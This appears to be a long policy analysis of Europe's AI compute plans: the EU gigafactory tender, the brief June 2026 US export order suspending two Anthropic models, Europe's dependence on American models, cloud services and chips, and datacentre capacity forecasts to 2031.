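The rules on control are stricter, requiring the company that leads a consortium to have its headquarters in the EU and European owners. Other members can come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or India, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips. A European-controlled gigafactory could therefore run on American chips, with an American cloud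 company using most of them, much as Microsoft uses the existing site at Sines.

### How large the gigafactories would be

Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 in total, about 12% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Europe would build the sites over several years, while the Nvidia figure covers one year.

The number of chips is uncertain. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes 100,000 chips per site as a minimum, while ECO describes it as a maximum. Under the tender's size requirements, the seven sites would have 250,000 chips after phase one and about 600,000 after both phases. Colossus 2 alone had about 440,000 in June 2026.

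A gigafactory's size also depends on whether the count is of actual chips or H100-equivalents. Sieker describes a gigafactory as 100,000 H100-equivalents, which takes only 40,000 of Nvidia's current chips. But the Portuguese bid seems to assume 100,000 actual chips. The government has promised a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 260 megawatts, if the bid wins. That is close to the 258 megawatts that 100,000 chips would need if each used 2.15 kilowatts, as at Colossus 2, and cooling and other overheads added 20%.

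In Epoch AI's cost model, 100,000 current Nvidia chips and their datacentre cost about $8.2 billion (€7.2 billion). At that rate, the 600,000 chips in the table and their datacentres would cost about €43 billion. Unless the consortia chose cheaper chips or prices fell, private partners would have to invest much more than €20 billion.

The programme will be smaller relative to Nvidia's output by the time the sites open. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, more than four times as many as in 2026. If the gigafactories had 700,000 chips of average 2026 performance, they would provide 2.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 3% of Nvidia's 2028 output. They will probably buy newer chips, so it is fairer to compare the number of chips. If Nvidia makes twice as many chips in 2028 as in 2026, 700,000 would be about 6% of the total, and phase one's 250,000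 would be about 2%.

The programme is much larger by European standards. At 2.15 kilowatts each, 700,000 chips would need about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, three quarters of what Europe 2031 projects for all European AI datacentres at the end of 2026. Phase one would add about a quarter to that projected total. The Associated Press reported that the sites would more than double the EU's computing power, but its comparison includes only the 19 public AI factories.

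### Whether Europe has the customers

Sieker argues that the Commission has concentrated on supplying compute without establishing who will use it. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, a common threshold for very large models. American companies had trained 28 of them, Chinese companies six, and Mistral, the only European developer to pass the threshold, two.

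Sieker describes two ways to run a gigafactory. In the anchor customer model, one or a few AI developers rent most of the site, as often happens in the United States. OpenAI, an example of how large such a customer can be, had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.7 million to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Sieker considers this model very unlikely in Europe because Mistral is the only local candidate.

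Mistral may not need a gigafactory, either. It already runs one of the EU's largest AI datacentres, in Paris, and the more compute it builds for itself, the less it has to rent. Its decision to build shows that a European developer can use a large site, but one such company can't fill seven gigafactories.

Sieker prefers the multi-client model, in which a gigafactory serves many companies, start-ups and universities with smaller needs. But these customers can also rent from hyperscalers or from "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips and often charge less, so gigafactories would have to offer more than chips, such as ready-made software and help for firms that have never trained a model. Sieker wants bidders to provide usage forecasts and customer commitments, and the tender calls for letters of intent and advance contracts.

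The type of customer also affects where the chips should go. The first and largest stage of training usually requires all the chips at one site, while inference and some later training can be spread over several. The Nordic and Baltic consortium's plan for sites in four countries is therefore better suited to serving many smaller customers than to training a frontier model.

The bidders seem to share some of Sieker's doubts. Three participants in the application process told the news site Reporter that companies' early interest was giving way to scepticism about the business model, according to Fakti.bg. Industry experts told the site that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to divide capacity equally between training and use, since they put demand at about 30% for training and 70% for use. The participants are anonymous and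 would benefit from easier terms, so their complaints may be partly a negotiating tactic, but Deutsche Telekom's public hesitation is consistent with what they say.

There is some evidence of demand. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a gigafactory near Prague, has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to use tens of megawatts. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* doesn't say how binding the agreements are. Even 50 megawatts would be only about a fifth of the power a 100,000-chip site needs.

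The growing use of AI in European business won't necessarily fill the gigafactories. When a firm in Lyon pays for an American model, the model's developer decides where to run it. A gigafactory gains a customer only if the developer rents space there or the firm runs an open-weight model there (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Attracting American developers and cloud companies would fill the sites more easily, but it would do less to make Europe independent of them.

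### The argument from strategic necessity

Virkkunen calls access to large-scale computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe". In a June 2026 report to the European Parliament, the Commission warned that relying on American cloud and AI providers exposes European data to foreign access and could lead to service interruptions.

This argument is strongest for governments, hospitals and other users that need services to keep running during a political dispute. For them, European compute may be worth having as insurance, even if it costs more or sometimes stands idle. But protecting critical services might take far fewer than 700,000 chips. The tender also calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven" operation, which makes it hard for operators to keep expensive chips in reserve.

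Training frontier models in Europe is the more ambitious aim, and it requires more compute. Sieker writes that Europe is also short of AI researchers, many of whom leave for the United States, and has tighter rules on collecting data from the web. Gigafactories alone wouldn't remove either obstacle.

The Commission also hopes that the sites will create demand for processors designed, and eventually made, in Europe. In *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Cytera (2026) argues that Europe should support AI compute rather than build a "semiconductor fortress". Expanding compute and supporting European chips could conflict, since waiting for competitive European chips would delay the sites by years. The Commission's agreements with American chipmakers suggest that it has put speed first for now.

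### Three alternatives

The EU could instead make it easier to build private datacentres, rent compute from existing providers, or help create a market in compute, as the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) proposes.

| Option | Cost to the public | When more compute is available |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, of which about €2 billion is reasonably firm | Around late 2028 to mid-2029 for phase one |
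| Private datacentres | Little direct spending | Some sites are already open |
| Renting from existing providers | About $29,000 to $161,000 per chip per year | As soon as a provider has free chips |
| A European market in compute | Probably small | Uncertain, because it works by helping developers borrow |

Private datacentres are the fastest way to add a lot of capacity. The Narvik site in Norway should have 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, before the EU has chosen its first gigafactory. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could bring more such sites, but American companies are likely to use many of them, as Microsoft probably will at Narvik.

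Environmental harm could also limit private building. Schmidt and Joyner estimate that European datacentres of all kinds emit 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and that building most of the planned sites could add almost 120 million tonnes. Gigafactories would also harm the environment, though the regulation requires them to have sustainable energy and water supplies.

Some gigafactory money might support sites that companies would build anyway. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the Czech datacentre is already under construction and will operate even if its bid fails. Public purchases could still make that site larger or reserve computing time there for European users. In Portugal, by contrast, the government has promised the grid connection only if the bid wins.

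Renting compute from existing providers would help researchers and small companies sooner. At the two rental prices in the earlier electricity comparison, $1,540 and $8,540 per megawatt-hour, a current Nvidia chip would cost about $29,000 to $161,000 a year to rent. The €2 billion of reasonably firm public money would therefore rent about 14,000 to 79,000 chips for a year. The lower price is more realistic for a buyer of this size.

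The gigafactory tender is also a plan to rent compute, so public users might get a similar amount of computing time for their money as they would from ordinary rental contracts. But the tender adds a reason to build new capacity under European control. Short rental contracts wouldn't provide that reason, and if European datacentres were nearly full, public users would mostly displace other customers. Contracts of five years or more could persuade a provider to expand, but then the public would have to wait for construction, as it does with gigafactories.

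ECFR's proposal would give banks a market price for future computing time, which they now lack when they judge loans to datacentre developers. If customers could buy this time on an open market, a bank could use the price for 2029 to estimate what a new site would earn. The developer could also sell part of its capacity in advance and show the bank the contracts.

The gigafactory tender does something similar for at most seven sites, by promising them public customers. A market could help any developer, including small ones without a government partner, and would need little public money. It would work only if enough companies traded on it and agreed on what they were trading, because an hour on an H100 is not the same product as an hour on a newer chip with more memory. EuroHPC could provide early reference prices by publishing what it pays for gigafactory time.

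## The June 2026 suspension of two American models and Europe's dependence

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. European users had no access for almost three weeks. The episode strengthened calls for more computing power in Europe, although European datacentres would not have kept either model running.

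### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its central demand was that Anthropic obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

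The ban applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company disabled the models for all customers and that its other models stayed available. Some accounts omit the effect on Americans. Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), for instance, describes a cut-off of non-US users.

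On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption included their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). French engineers at approved American companies could therefore use the model, but French companies could not.

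Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, though news reports range from two to about three weeks. It is less clear when European partners regained access to Mythos 5, because on June 30 Anthropic had restored it only to American organisations and was still discussing access for others with the government.

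In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had worried officials. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and doesn't require notice to customers.

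### Legal basis and evidence

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries. (A few reports instead name a 2025 classification for model weights, but the published letter doesn't cite it.)

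Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation is about countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered citizens of every American ally. The department had advised since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable 5's users see only its answers, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic releases the technology to them.

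The department's best reply is probably that a foreign developer could use distillation, training its own model on many of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. American rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing to decide.

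The technical case is also unclear. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic is not neutral, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

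Four members of Congress from both parties wrote on June 18 to ask for the government's evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

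Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. The company had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. If so, European users lost access because of a dispute they had no part in, and good relations between Brussels and Washington would not have protected them.

### European reactions

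The European Commission responded with restraint, with its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the effects on European users. National politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, according to Fortune (2026). Many national politicians looked to Mistral. European experts agreed that the suspension was a wake-up call but disagreed on how to respond, The Decoder reports.

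Businesses seem less worried. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites agreements that the French defence company Thales and Spain's Telefónica made with Google Cloud in May. These predate the suspension, so they don't show how companies responded to it. The article also quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's CNRS, who says that most European firms still put productivity and performance first, although their concern about sovereignty is growing.

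The suspension does not appear to have changed any EU policy. The Commission had published its Tech Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before Lutnick's letter, as DigiconAsia notes. The package's Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up datacentre permits and rate cloud and AI services on four levels of sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says one aim is to ensure no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public services. The suspension strengthened the Commission's argument for the act, which was still not law in late November.

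In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Europeans may therefore have to wait for new models even when Washington issues no formal order.

### Four kinds of dependence

The June order affected only models. Europe also depends on American cloud companies, American-designed chips and Asian chip plants, and losing each would have a different effect.

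American models are what Europe could lose most quickly. In June, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 was three days old and customers could return to earlier models. If Washington barred Europeans from every American model, any European product that sends requests to one would stop working, from coding assistants to customer service. Developers might switch a simple tool to another model in a day, but a bank or hospital would need much longer to test the replacement.

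Mistral's models are the main European substitute. Companies can also use open-weight models, because no government can remotely switch off a copy that a company has downloaded and runs on its own machines. These models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many of the strongest come from China, where developers could stop publishing new ones. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) therefore describes heavy reliance on either American or Chinese models as a serious weakness.

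Losing American cloud services would do far more harm. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. Their customers could lose stored files, databases and business software as well as AI, possibly within hours. The French council thinks a large or lasting cut-off is unlikely, but cites smaller cases. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

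Washington may also have a firmer legal basis for stopping cloud services than it had for the June order. The Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. European cloud companies could take over part of the work, but not quickly. Even if they held all of the remaining 30% of the market, they would have to more than triple in size to replace the American companies. Large customers often need months or years to move their systems, and they couldn't move data after losing access to it.

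A ban on chip sales would affect Europe gradually, because chips already there would keep working. Europe would first lose new deliveries, and later repairs and software updates. World AI compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year, so if Europe had 5% of it and received no new chips, its share would fall to 2.3% after one year and 1% after two.

Europe has no good substitute for American chips. Google's and AMD's chips are American too, and Huawei can't make enough for China. Even a competitive European design might not free Europe from American control, since US export rules also cover advanced chips that foreign plants make with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access kept that provision's worldwide reach.

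The fourth dependence is on TSMC in Taiwan and on the South Korean memory makers. If a war, blockade or earthquake stopped their production, Europe's existing datacentres would keep working, but there would be few new chips to add. American companies buy from the same plants, so the United States would be in much the same position and Europe would not fall further behind it. No European plant could replace them. The plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older kinds of chips, mainly for cars and industry.

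### Whether compute on European soil protects access

Datacentres in Europe would not have helped in June. The order covered every destination and every foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve Europeans from Frankfurt, just as it did from Virginia. The American cloud companies that resell Fable 5 also lost it, and Anthropic had to restore access through them separately.

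What a local site protects depends on who owns it and on what the Americans cut off.

| Datacentre in Europe | Order against models | Order against cloud services | Order against chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned | Closed American models stop | Service to Europeans stops | Existing chips keep working |
| European-owned, rented to an American cloud company | Closed American models stop | The American service stops, but the owner keeps the chips | Existing chips keep working |
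| European-owned and European-run | Closed American models stop | Service continues | Existing chips keep working |

European ownership of a datacentre makes a difference only if the United States cuts off cloud services. A European-run site could then keep serving customers with Mistral's models or open-weight ones. If a US order covered only models, an American-owned site could do this too.

The existing site at Sines, where Microsoft uses chips that Nscale owns, belongs in the middle row if "European" includes the United Kingdom. If Washington barred Microsoft from serving Europeans, Nscale would still have working chips. It would need its own cloud software to offer them to other customers, and its contract might prevent it from offering them while Microsoft kept paying.

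At an American-owned site, the host government could order the company to continue the service, or could even take over the building. Neither would be easy, because a cloud service also relies on the company's software, engineers and login systems, some of which may be in the United States. The French council concludes that hosting computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

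Partnerships such as the one between Thales and Google are harder to classify. A European operator could presumably keep the machines running after a break with Google, but it would no longer get updates. Unpatched security flaws would then make the service riskier over time. Existing Nvidia chips would similarly run today's models without new software but might struggle with later ones.

Buying chips outright doesn't end American authority over them either. Under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need new American approval if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Spanish datacentre that had served only European customers would need permission before giving a Chinese company access to computing power above the rule's threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI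 Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously said providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

The rule doesn't restrict European customers. Existing datacentres that serve Chinese companies without a licence risk "future export restrictions", Morrison Foerster reports. The United States would find it difficult to disable chips already installed in someone else's datacentre, but it can block further deliveries to owners who keep serving those companies.

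### What Europe could do in return

Europe could retaliate most strongly through the Dutch company ASML, because TSMC needs its EUV machines to make Nvidia's chips. No American company could replace ASML within a few years. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. Two other Dutch companies, ASM International and BE Semiconductor, make important tools for depositing very thin films and for joining chips together.

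Refusing to sell new ASML machines would take a long time to have an effect, because chip plants already have many of them. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would work sooner, since the machines need constant maintenance. But TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would suffer before any American AI company did, and Europe would lose part of its own supply of AI chips. This would be a disproportionate response to losing a chatbot for 18 days, though perhaps a credible one to a long ban on cloud services or chips.

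The United States could also retaliate through ASML's American parts. ASML makes its EUV light sources at a subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington has long used the American content of ASML's machines to claim a say in where they go. This lets it block sales but not force them, so it couldn't directly overrule a Dutch refusal. But if it held back the light sources, ASML couldn't finish new EUV machines for anyone. Chip plants in Europe also need tools from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

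The Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses ASML's exports. The Netherlands would therefore have to risk its most valuable company in a dispute on behalf of 27 countries, some of which might prefer to make their own arrangements with Washington.

Europe's other advantage is its market of about 450 million people. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU restrict a country's companies when that country uses trade to force a change in European policy. The June order might not have qualified, because it demanded nothing from Europe. Even if it had, the Commission's examination can normally take up to four months, and the controls ended in less than three weeks. Restricting American cloud companies would also hurt the European firms that depend on them.

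Public purchasing is a milder tool. The French council wants governments to favour European suppliers, which would give those suppliers a reason to expand before any crisis. This would be slow, and public bodies might pay more for weaker services in the meantime.

American companies have their own reasons to resist cut-offs. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in June, and Bove notes that the government's power to turn off its models was a risk to those plans. This commercial pressure may do more than ASML to protect Europeans from day to day, but Anthropic still complied with the order the same day, despite objecting publicly. American developers also wanted the order withdrawn quickly because their customers at home had lost access too. If they learn to verify nationality, Washington could cut off only foreigners, with much less disruption to Americans.

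## Forecasts and scenarios to 2031

On June 11, 2026, a group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031*. It combines a story about Europe's dependence on foreign AI with a compute forecast for each region. *Europe 2031* projects that the world's AI datacentre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 373 gigawatts by 2031. Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts by then, but its share would still be only slightly above 5%.

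The 2026 share for the United States in the table comes from Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), and the gigawatts follow from the shares.

| | Share, early 2026 | Capacity, early 2026 | Share, 2031 | Capacity, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 24 GW | A little under 70% | 255 GW |
| China | 11% | 3 GW | 15% | 56 GW |
| Europe | 5% | 1.5 GW | 5.6% | 21 GW |
| Rest of the world | 4% | 1 GW | 11% | 41 GW |
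| World | 100% | 30 GW | 100% | 373 GW |

### How the forecast works

Europe 2031 first estimates the world's total AI compute, which used to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and now grows by a factor of about 2.2. It forecasts that growth will slow to a factor of 1.25 by 2031, mainly because chipmakers won't have enough EUV machines. According to a May 2026 draft, the 2031 figure is based on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which expected 300 gigawatts in 2030. Europe 2031 extended this by a year with a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

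The table below reconstructs the years in between by letting growth slow smoothly. It treats every figure as a year-end one.

| End of | World growth in the year | World capacity | Added in the year | European capacity | European share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 30 GW | | 1.5 GW | 5% |
| 2026 | 2.2 times | 66 GW | 36 GW | 2 GW | 3% |
| 2027 | 1.75 times | 116 GW | 50 GW | | |
| 2028 | 1.5 times | 173 GW | 58 GW | 14 GW | 8% |
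| 2029 | 1.35 times | 234 GW | 61 GW | | |
| 2030 | 1.28 times | 300 GW | 65 GW | | |
| 2031 | 1.24 times | 373 GW | 73 GW | 21 GW | 5.6% |

Growth slows in percentage terms, but the world still adds twice as much capacity in 2031 as in 2026.

Europe 2031 then checks whether EUV machines could print that many chips. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031, which in theory could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. Europe 2031 counts only half of this, or 390 to 430 gigawatts, because some machines make chips for other products, and memory and packaging also limit production. The forecast needs 343 gigawatts of new capacity, which is below that ceiling, but the ceiling depends heavily on the 50% assumption. If AI chips took 70% of the machines' output, it would be about 550 to 610 gigawatts.

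The European figure comes from the register of existing and announced sites described earlier, and assumes that developers will build most of them. France has 37% of the 2031 total, or nearly 8 gigawatts. In the May draft, France had 24% of a total of about 17.5 gigawatts, or 4.2 gigawatts. French plans therefore account for the whole increase in the European total since that draft.

A handful of announcements can change the forecast this much in a few weeks. AI World found that the ten largest projects make up more than half of Europe's planned capacity. It also warns that the register may count one Dutch project twice, because the site could become one of the EU's gigafactories. AI World's own figures for France are hard to reconcile with the forecast. They put the country at 2.4 gigawatts, or 35.3% of the continent's capacity, which implies a European total of only 6.8 gigawatts.

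For China, Europe 2031 uses the AI Futures Project's forecast of a share of about 15%. For the rest of the world, it lists announced projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that add up to almost 24 gigawatts. An 11% share would be about 41 gigawatts, so the other 17 would have to come from smaller or unannounced sites. Europe 2031 assigns the remaining 255 gigawatts to the United States without separately checking whether American companies could build and power that much.

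### Whether 2 gigawatts can be 5%

As the table shows, Europe's 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 would be only 3% of the world total, while a 5% share would require 3.3 gigawatts. The 2 gigawatts come from the register, but the 5% is an assumption. Europe 2031 presents it as a decline from the 6% to 7% that the 2025 cluster survey suggested.

Chip production gives a separate estimate of the world total. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and almost 1 million from Huawei. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, which adds another 3 million for the two quarters. At Colossus 2's compute per megawatt, these 27 million need about 23 gigawatts of IT power, or 27 to 34 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. World capacity would then be 57 to 64 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and Europe's share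 3.1% to 3.5%. (This leaves out some chips and assumes that operators install the rest by the end of the year.)

Differences in how sources measure power could explain part of the gap. The 30-gigawatt starting point covers all the power datacentres use, including cooling. If the European register lists only IT power, Europe's 2 gigawatts would be 2.4 to 3 gigawatts on the same basis, or roughly 4% to 5% of the world total. The same correction would raise Europe's 2031 share to 7% or 8%. With or without the correction, the register implies that Europe's share will rise from the end of 2026 to 2031.

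Fast growth doesn't by itself raise a region's share:

New share = old share × (regional growth ÷ world growth)

World capacity grows about 12-fold between the start of 2026 and 2031. If Europe began with 1.5 gigawatts and grew tenfold, its share would fall from 5% to 4%. If it grew 14-fold, to 21 gigawatts, its share would rise only to 5.6%. Meanwhile, America's lead over Europe would widen from about 22 gigawatts to more than 230.

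The temporary rise to 8% in 2028 is the hardest part of the European forecast to believe. It implies about 14 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, seven times as much as two years earlier. Europe would add only 7 gigawatts in the following three years. Lists of announced projects often show this kind of early peak, because developers promise early opening dates and have announced few of the sites they will open in five years. Some of the 2028 capacity will probably arrive later, which would flatten the peak and the decline after it.

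### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's first compute forecast is older, so more of it can be checked. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), published with *AI 2027* that April, Romeo Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65, so compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. He thought memory and packaging would limit production until 2027, after which a wafer shortage would slow its growth to a factor of about 1.25 a year.

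| End of | World total, H100-equivalents | Datacentre power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW |

Dean was close on computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. His figure for 2026 now looks slightly low, because adding the 27 million from this year's production to Stanford HAI's 17.1 million for the end of 2025 gives about 44 million.

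The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI datacentres at the end of 2025, twice his estimate, because each H100-equivalent needed about twice as much power as he expected. In his table, Europe's 2 gigawatts would be 7% of the world total at the end of 2026, a total the world had already passed a year earlier.

Europe 2031 takes its starting point from measured capacity and its end point from the AI Futures Project. If the revised forecast still assumes too little power per chip, 300 gigawatts in 2030 is too low for the compute it represents, and Europe's 21 gigawatts would be a smaller share of the true total.

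The AI Futures Project cut its forecast for 2030 from 435 gigawatts to 300. According to the May draft, the revised forecast gives the United States 87% of AI compute in 2026 and China 11%. In 2030 the shares are 84% and nearly 16%, which leaves almost nothing for other countries. Customs data suggest that this is too little. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 and China around 10%, so other countries probably received about 12%. Europe 2031 departed from the revision on this point with good reason.

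### Lower forecasts

The IEA expects much slower growth than Europe 2031. In the IEA's 2026 update, electricity use at AI datacentres triples by 2030, while in Europe 2031, AI capacity grows tenfold between the end of 2025 and 2030. Datacentres with 300 gigawatts of capacity would use about 1,600 to 2,100 terawatt-hours a year if they drew 60% to 80% of their maximum power on average, whereas the IEA projects 945 terawatt-hours for all datacentres.

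The American figure of 255 gigawatts is especially high. At the same rate of use, it would take about 1,300 to 1,800 terawatt-hours a year, or at least a third of all the electricity the United States now uses. The IEA expects American datacentres to need an extra 240 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Either the IEA's forecast is far too low, or power supply will limit the United States before chip supply does. If power is the limit, companies could install some of those chips elsewhere, and Europe would be one of the places competing for them.

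Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) puts AI capacity in 2030 at half of Europe 2031's figure. Its starting point of 2.3 gigawatts must be based on a much narrower definition of AI capacity, since Colossus 2 alone had nearly a gigawatt in 2026. Its 66-fold growth therefore can't be compared with the 12-fold growth in Europe 2031.

Forecasts for Europe cover datacentres of every kind, but they help show how many of the announced AI sites might open. Naschert and Dlin (2025) report a 451 Research forecast that the power provided to all European datacentres will grow from 21.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 36 gigawatts in 2030, an increase of 14.7 gigawatts. Europe 2031 has AI sites alone adding about 19 gigawatts between the end of 2026 and 2031.

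The European industry is somewhat more optimistic. EUDCA's *New 2026 State of European Data Centres* (2026) forecasts that demand for IT power will grow by 17% a year through 2031. A chart in MUFG's *Europe Data Center Market* (2026), based on EUDCA data, shows demand rising from 10.4 in 2026 to 23.6 in 2031, apparently in gigawatts. Meeting that 13.2-gigawatt increase in average demand would require perhaps 16 to 22 gigawatts of capacity. The increase could accommodate most of the announced AI sites, but only if little of it goes to ordinary cloud services.

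### How the European share changes with the assumptions

Europe's 2031 share depends mainly on how many of the announced sites developers complete and how fast the rest of the world builds. Europe's capacity can be written as:

European capacity in 2031 = 2 GW + completion rate × 19 GW

The high case for the world in 2031 is about 540 gigawatts, which is the AI Futures Project's original forecast of 435 gigawatts for 2030 multiplied by 1.25 for one more year of growth. The low case is about 190 gigawatts, based on the same growth from Structure Research's forecast of 150 gigawatts for 2030.

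| Announced European sites completed | European capacity | Share if world has 190 GW | Share if world has 370 GW | Share if world has 540 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 GW | 11.1% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| 75% | 16 GW | 8.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 11.5 GW | 6.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 7 GW | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

If world capacity grows as Europe 2031 expects, Europe needs to complete almost 90% of the announced capacity to have 5% of the world total in 2031. If it completes half, its share will be about the 3% calculated for the end of 2026.

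The extreme results are less likely than they look, because the two assumptions are connected. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers would cancel sites in Europe as well as in America, so an 11% share in a slow-growing world is improbable. Strong demand would speed up building everywhere. If European completion were 50% in the low case, 75% in the middle case and 100% in the high case, Europe's share would be between 4% and 6% in all three. The main risk to that share is a problem that affects Europe alone, such as slow grid connections.

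The IEA projects that European datacentres will use 45 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, which corresponds to 6 to 9 gigawatts of capacity. Even if all of it went to AI, that would be less than half the capacity of the register's announced sites, which suggests a low completion rate. But the IEA also expects slower growth worldwide, so its European figure belongs with the low case, where a 50% completion rate gives Europe about 6%.

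### The story and its authors

Europe 2031's *About* (2026) states that the storyline "is not meant to be a prediction". It names seven contributors, including Daan Juijn of the Brussels think tank Arq Foundation, the venture capitalist Judith Dada, and Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their material into fiction. The group worked mostly in its free time, with limited funding from Arq. The project took no money from the AI industry, though some members work or invest in that industry.

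The story follows Caroline, a fictional European Commission official, from 2025 to 2031. In 2027 an open-weight model with strong hacking skills leads to a wave of ransomware. European organisations that had switched to weaker local AI systems suffer most. The United States and China then ban open-weight frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones.

In 2029 a shortage of compute leads Washington to ration AI by country, and most of Europe loses half its allocation. The EU considers trade retaliation but can't get enough votes. American AI companies buy struggling European carmakers in 2030 and turn their plants into robot factories. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML, and Europe has to choose between American protection, closer ties with China and isolation.

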